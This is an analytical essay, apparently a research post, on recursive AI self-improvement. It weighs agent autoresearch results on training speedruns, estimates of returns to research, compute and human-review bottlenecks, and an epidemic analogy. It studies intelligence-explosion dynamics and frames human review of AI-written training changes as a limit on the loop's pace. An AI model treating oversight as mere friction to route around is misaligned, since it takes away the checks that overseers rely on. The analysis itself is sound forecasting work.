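Karpathy ran a related experiment, called autoresearch, in March 2026. An AI agent spent two days changing the code that trains a small model, with about five minutes of training per attempt. According to Fortune (2026), it tried 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the same 20 changes cut a larger model's training time by about 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Karpathy had missed these changes when he tuned the code himself. Most were small,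 such as new values for the optimiser's constants, and he said they were not yet groundbreaking research.

His code still had a lot of room for improvement when the agent started. Willison (2026) records that it took 3.04 hours in January, and changes made before the agent started had cut that by a third by March. Many of the improvements up to January came from the speedrun, so ideas already used up in one project can still be new to another.

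Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that the company's later system went further on the small-model test, matching the quality of the best community result with 1.3 times less training time. According to BestHub's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step*, the gain came from giving the model a richer memory for short sequences of text, which is a bigger change than a new constant.

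The same system improved the speedrun record by only about 3%, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. Depletion would produce a smaller gain on the speedrun, since people had worked on it for two years and on Karpathy's test for a few months at most. But the company reported both results itself, and the tests differ in other ways.

### When a stronger model returns to the same task

Anthropic tests its own models on a task of this kind, in which they speed up code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Those speedups are 1.6 and 5.7 doublings (own arithmetic), so there were still improvements left to find when Opus 4 stopped.

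But a large speed-up may reflect inefficient starting code more than good ideas. Cunningham and Shetty mention a 142-fold speed-up on another benchmark, which an agent achieved by replacing slow Python code with calls to a standard library. An expert could have done the same, and the change added no new ideas to the field. METR similarly argues that agents may solve "toy" problems well and still contribute nothing to algorithms that people have already optimised heavily.

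Part of a newer model's lead can also come from recall, because its training data usually includes more of the record-setting solutions. In an early version of its study, METR started agents from record 12 of the speedrun. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements and named the technique behind record 14. METR discarded those runs and moved the start to record 78, and no model then showed any knowledge of later records.

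Prime Intellect's comparison between models is better evidence, since all had the same starting code, rules and type of hardware, although the agent software differed. Fable 5 closed ten times as much of the gap as GPT-5.5. It ran for much longer, but was also well ahead after one day. Yet almost every model found the same winning ideas, all similar to published ones. Prime Intellect attributes the difference to how the models ran experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after a single bad run, or mistook a bug of their own for a flaw in the idea. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and went back to ideas that had failed earlier.

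Revisiting earlier ideas helped because the value of an idea depended on what else was in the recipe. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a constant after other changes. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately and found some that helped together. The depletion models in the earlier sections don't account for this, because they assume that a discarded idea is known and will stay worthless.

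Noise also makes small improvements harder to confirm. Random variation between training runs is about the same size whether an improvement saves 2% or 1%, so confirming the smaller one takes about four times as many runs (own arithmetic). Late in a contest, the number of runs needed per gain can therefore rise because the gains are getting smaller, even if plenty of them remain.

This evidence does not show that agents can reopen a problem with their own ideas. By May 2026, Prime Intellect had let Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 search the optimiser track with internet access for *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). After about 10,000 training runs, Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, ahead of a human record of 2,990. When the rules demanded new ideas, neither agent could improve the baseline, and they needed human proposals to keep going. At one point Opus 4.7 stopped and reported that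 it had exhausted the search. After a restart, it read a new public proposal, a variant of Muon, and added it to its recipe.

The human record on that track then fell from 2,990 to 2,600, the figure Prime Intellect used in its later comparison. People were still finding improvements on a problem where the May agents had stopped finding any.

The Erdős problems in mathematics come closer to a pool that we can count, because a solved problem leaves the list. Terence Tao described AI as good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems", and after the first fifty or so, people were making progress on only one or two. That is roughly what happens when a searcher of fixed ability runs out of problems it can solve. However, we can't tell how hard the open problems are by counting them. Tao also pointed out that AI tools either solve a problem or fail, so we can't see how close they came on the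 unsolved ones. Cunningham and Shetty had collected his remarks by April 2026, and much stronger models have appeared since.

### What a contest leaves out

A contest can run out of ideas that its rules allow while the wider field still has many. In January 2025, someone trained the speedrun model in 2.77 minutes, when the official record was 2.99, by changing how the program splits text into tokens. The run appears in Jordan's log as notable but outside the rules, which fix the tokenization.

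The speedrun model is also small, with 124 million parameters, and METR's April note warns that tricks that work only at that scale probably won't carry over to models with more than 100 billion. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* adds that contestants can exploit quirks of the benchmark. Jordan says some of the methods are unlikely to scale, but reports that the October 2024 recipe trained a model twelve times as large for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. Muon's later use in very large models also suggests that some of the ideas transfer.

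The contests also select for problems where ideas are cheap to test. A speedrun attempt takes under two minutes, whereas METR notes that developers may not learn whether a change to frontier model training works until they have spent millions of dollars on computing. People and agents can try the cheap ideas quickly, but a record of that search contains almost no information about ideas that are too expensive to try.

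## Is the whole feedback loop above one now, and what besides depletion could hold it down?

The returns to research, r, measure only how much research effort improves software. A self-improving system also needs better software to produce more research effort, and that link is weak while people still do much of the work. So the whole loop can be below the threshold of one even when r is above it. Estimates of r for AI are close to one. The best public estimate of the whole loop, from September 2026, implies that its strength is a little over half the threshold.

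### Where the estimates of r come from

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied five kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. They estimated 0.825 for computer chess, where they had the best data. The other central values below are the ones Forethought reports, and the intervals are from the original study.

| Software | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | 0.8 | – |
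| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of training data | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

Only the interval for logic solvers lies entirely above one, and those programs have the least to do with modern AI.

Erdil and colleagues also warn against estimating r by dividing a technology's growth rate by the growth rate of research, the shortcut that gave an r of 5 for chips. For chess, it probably overestimated the returns substantially. It gives too high an r when progress is slowing and too low an r when progress is speeding up (own derivation). Both of the 2026 estimates below use it.

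### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five steps

The earlier sections used Davidson and Houlden's middle value of 1.2. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* derives this value by adjusting the estimate for computer vision five times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards | Where the size of the adjustment comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value, computer vision | 1.4 | Data on training efficiency and numbers of researchers |
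| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 | Small machine-learning experiments (a factor of 1.7) and studies of human productivity (2.5) |
| Better fine-tuning, prompting and supporting software | 4 | Judgement |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| No new scales of hardware to design for | 1.7 | Two measured doubling times, 9 and 16 months |
| Returns get worse before full automation | 1.2 | A guess at the distance to the limit of software |

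In the second row, a company whose training becomes twice as efficient can use the saving to train a more capable model, which Davidson and Houlden judge to be worth about two doublings in the number of AI copies. In the last row, they apply their steady decline in r to the years before full automation, with the limit ten orders of magnitude away. They expect about three of the ten to be used up by 2030.

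The result is sensitive to choices that we can't settle with the data. If the factor in the second row were 1.7, the final value would be 1.0, and if it were 2.5, the final value would be 1.5. Keeping all the adjustments but starting from either end of the interval for computer vision gives 0.7 or 2.0 (own arithmetic). Davidson and Houlden use a wider range, 0.4 to 3.6, and say that guesswork influences their results.

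Forethought's earlier report started from the same 1.4 and applied similar corrections more loosely. It allowed up to a doubling for better fine-tuning and faster thinking, and up to another doubling for new capabilities. This led to a best guess of 1 to 4, which the report then halved to account for fixed hardware.

### A newer estimate, with two conditions

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating better AI as equivalent to more copies. On that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model separates two kinds of progress:

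- Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing, on the tasks it can already do.
- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

Efficiency and capability each have their own returns, and progress can keep accelerating only if both returns are above one. Improving efficiency alone can't sustain the acceleration because the tasks that only people can do hold up everything else. Improving capability alone can't either, because the company has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks.

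Tadepalli pools four estimates of how fast the computing needed for a fixed task has fallen, and gets an efficiency gain of 2.5-fold per year. Staff at the leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold per year, and the ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth (in logarithms) is 1.07. His preferred estimate of efficiency alone, from the prices of models that anyone can download, would raise the ratio to about 1.4 (own arithmetic), but it covers few models and a short period.

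He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Based on his estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in the horizon to software and the rest to computing. This gives returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

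His comparison with earlier work includes two estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, March 2025 | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025, language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025, computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Tadepalli, October 2026, efficiency only | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |

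When Tadepalli drew all his inputs at random from their ranges, both conditions held in 49% of draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, and I agree, since the draws only reflect how widely the published estimates differ. The more useful result is that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress accelerated indefinitely, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

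His model also leaves out the computing used for experiments, as he acknowledges. If that computing counts as half of research input and has grown 3.3-fold a year, as the total stock of AI chips has, the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to about 0.9 (own arithmetic).

### The loop as it is today

All of these estimates concern what would happen if AI did the research, or if recent trends in automation continued. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks whether today's AI already speeds up research enough. The answer is a product of three numbers:

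$$\text{returns to research} \times \text{response of research to capability} \times \text{response of capability to efficiency} > 1$$

Cunningham and his co-authors measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. They set the returns to research at one, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while staff and computing have also roughly tripled. To estimate how much efficiency raises the index, they use Epoch AI's data on how the index rises with training compute, and assume that better algorithms help as much as more computing. Each doubling of efficiency then adds about 4.5 points to the index (own arithmetic from their figure of 6.5).

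They have almost no direct evidence for the middle number, but they can work out how large it has to be. With returns of one, the loop sustains itself if doubling efficiency also doubles research effort. So a gain of 4.5 points on the index has to double research effort, which is about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

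To see how far off that is, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, staff at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, below the threshold.

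The table shows the strength of the loop for different gains over the same 16 points. The second and third rows use the range from METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026. All the figures are my own calculations and assume returns of one.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic staff) | 9% | 0.56 |
| 2 times (top of METR's survey) | 4% | 0.28 |
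| 1.4 times (bottom of METR's survey) | 2% | 0.14 |
| 12 times | 15% | 1 |

Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Besides, it describes how much faster people do their own work, and a company's research output rises by less because research needs more than labour.

The estimate of the returns to research could instead be too low. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training at the largest scale to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. With the tenfold figure, the threshold drops to about 7% per point, and the fourfold gain would put the loop at about 1.2, by my arithmetic. I would still guess that the loop is below one today, because getting it above one requires both the highest estimate of progress and a productivity gain that few people believe, but the margin is too small for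 me to be confident.

### Why the estimate is probably rising

The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the response to each new point has probably grown. Cunningham and his co-authors remark that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research productivity than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. As an invented example, suppose research was 1.5 times as productive as at the start after the first ten points, and four times as productive after all sixteen. Then the first ten points added 4% each and the last six about 16% each, which is around the threshold (own arithmetic).

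Several figures from the companies point the same way:

- Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about AI research. Models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

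Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and the OpenAI figure measures spending. But spending gives a second way to estimate the middle number. If a company buys AI labour sensibly, the response of research to capability equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI, multiplied by how much one point on the index is worth compared with more copies. Cunningham and his co-authors estimate this second factor at 0.15 to 0.3, using older data.

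Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI for the loop to reach one. At 0.15, the whole budget would not be quite enough (own arithmetic). Nobody outside the companies knows the current share. If it is 10%, the loop's strength is only 0.1 to 0.2, a third or less of the estimate from productivity surveys. This gap suggests that the loop's strength is poorly known.

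Two of the co-authors, Cunningham and Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" in a METR note and describe it as a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Too little computing for experiments

If AI provided unlimited researchers but a company had the same chips as before, whether progress sped up would depend on how well extra thought could replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above one, each input can replace the other, but if it is below one, the scarce input eventually limits the total.

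The table shows how much research effort rises when AI multiplies research labour while the computing for experiments stays fixed. The two inputs have equal weight at the start (own arithmetic).

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times the effort | 3,200 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

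Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the choices of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. They found that the companies shifted heavily towards computing as wages rose and computing became much cheaper, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. On that estimate, scarce computing would not stop a self-improvement loop.

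But models also grew very quickly. If researchers have to test their ideas at close to the size of the newest model, what matters is how many large experiments they can run, and each of those became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. Counting experiments this way, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. With an elasticity below one, the loop could accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

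The data can't distinguish between the two estimates. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing went to research, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. As a result, the number of large experiments never changes in their data, and they admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and his co-authors cite a very different estimate from Epoch AI, that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

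The first estimate is fragile too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing in another way. They describe all their checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but this one moved the estimate from above one to below it.

The main question is therefore whether small experiments are good enough. Forethought argues that they may be, because OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the compute. It adds that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu reply in effect that better algorithms also make the newest model more powerful by the same factor, so a company can run no more experiments at that scale than before. In their model, extrapolating from small AI models doesn't help either unless researchers keep getting better at it.

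Training time is a related limit, because a company can't use a new model until it has trained it, which can take months. Forethought answers that the company can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a two-month run could shrink to 20 days and still produce a model with ten times the effective computing. Training time therefore slows the loop but doesn't necessarily stop it.

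### Work that only people can do

People limit the loop in much the same way. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do a share α of research tasks and has unlimited computing, research effort can rise by at most a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With his value of 0.61, automating half of the tasks raises effort at most sixfold, because people move to the other half. Automating 90% raises it at most about 370-fold. If no task can make up for another (σ = 0), the limits are only twofold and tenfold (own arithmetic).

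Reviewing the AI's work could be one of these tasks. If a company requires a person to approve every change to its training code, and AI can write changes faster than people can read them, review limits the pace of research. Davidson and Houlden exclude such delays by assuming that nobody pauses research to understand a development, check that it is safe or assess a legal risk.

In Burtsev's terms, slow review lowers closure. In the earlier example where R_AI was 1.2, a review backlog that cut closure from 0.8 to 0.6 would lower R_AI to 0.9. A rise in the hardness of ideas from 2 to 2.7 would have the same effect (own arithmetic). Someone who knew only R_AI could not tell whether the company needed more reviewers or had run out of easy ideas.

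### Growth spurts

AI may also be good at improving some parts of a system and bad at improving others. Cunningham and his co-authors model this with two processes that each add to the total computing needed, only one of which AI can improve.

Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computing, 50 for each of two processes. The table shows what happens as AI improves the second process (own arithmetic). The last column is the percentage gain in overall efficiency from a 1% improvement in the second process.

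| Improvement in the second process | Total cost | Overall gain in efficiency | Effect of a further 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | – | 0.5% |
| 10 times | 55 | 1.8 times | 0.09% |
| 100 times | 50.5 | 1.98 times | 0.01% |

Overall efficiency can at most double unless somebody improves the first process. By the last row, the feedback is about a fiftieth of what it was, even if the second process still has as many undiscovered improvements as ever, because each one now adds little to overall efficiency. The loop can be above one for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and his co-authors call a growth spurt. The loop could start again if AI learned to improve the first process.

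Like Cunningham and Shetty, they expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. If so, an early acceleration is quite likely to be temporary.

They mention data as another possible bottleneck. Filtering bad text out of the training data seems to be a one-time gain, but AI might be able to help produce new material for later stages of training.

### The same problem in 2020

Epidemiologists faced the same difficulty in the spring of 2020, when Re fell in many countries mainly because people had cut their contacts. For example, a virus might have an R0 of 3 in two countries, with Re down to 0.8 in both (my own arithmetic, assuming that everyone is equally susceptible).

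| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people infected so far | 5% | 73% |
| Contacts, compared with normal | 28% | 100% |
| Re now | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Re if contacts return to normal | 2.85 | 0.8 |

Country A has nearly its whole epidemic ahead of it, while B has passed herd immunity. Nobody could distinguish them using case counts alone, but an antibody survey like the one in Manaus would show the difference.

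Changes in behaviour can also hold Re near one for a long time. Suppose people in the town of 10,000, where R0 is 2, reduce their contacts as they see more illness around them, halving them when 50 people are infectious and cutting them to a third when 100 are. When 5% of the town has been infected, the number of infectious people levels off at about 45, with four or five new infections a day (own arithmetic), and then falls very slowly as immunity builds up. Someone who saw only the case counts might think the disease was close to running out of people to infect, when 95% of the town was still susceptible.

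If people slowed AI research whenever it seemed too fast, as Forethought suggests they might, it could reach a similar plateau with most of the easy ideas still unfound.

### Counting the ideas that are left

For a few parts of AI development, something like an antibody survey is possible. Cunningham and his co-authors give the example of kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a chip. Engineers can compare a kernel's speed with the chip's maximum. A kernel that runs at 50% of the maximum can become at most twice as fast, however many researchers work on it. If kernels take up 60% of the time in a training run and all run at half their maximum speed, perfect kernels would make the whole run about 1.4 times as fast (own arithmetic).

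Some gains in training data can also be counted. Tadepalli lists removing duplicated text from web data among the easy gains that AI research has already used up. A company could measure how much duplicated text remains.

These methods don't work for training algorithms or architectures, because nobody knows the minimum amount of computation that learning requires. The closest substitute is Davidson and Houlden's comparison with human learning, but it gives a range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which is far too wide for detecting depletion.

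Another approach is to test the other explanations directly by changing one input at a time. In the table, research labour and computing for experiments start with equal weight and have an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 (own arithmetic, assuming no duplicated work).

| Situation | Pace of progress | Effect of doubling research labour | Effect of doubling computing for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
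| At the start | 1 | +33% | +33% |
| Half of the easy ideas are gone | 0.5 | +33% | +33% |
| AI has multiplied labour by 100, with the same computing | 2 | +0.5% | +98% |

Depletion makes every unit of effort less productive but doesn't change the percentage gain from increasing each input. Under a computing bottleneck, extra labour adds almost nothing, while extra computing adds a lot. Similarly, if hiring a few more reviewers sped everything up, that would point to a shortage of reviewers.

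Cunningham and his co-authors suggest that companies run this test by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing. That would be expensive, so they offer two cheaper versions. A company could vary AI labour instead of human labour, or ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The managers' answers would be guesses, but I think they would still be informative if the same people answered every few months, because a bottleneck would change the ratio between the answers and depletion would not.
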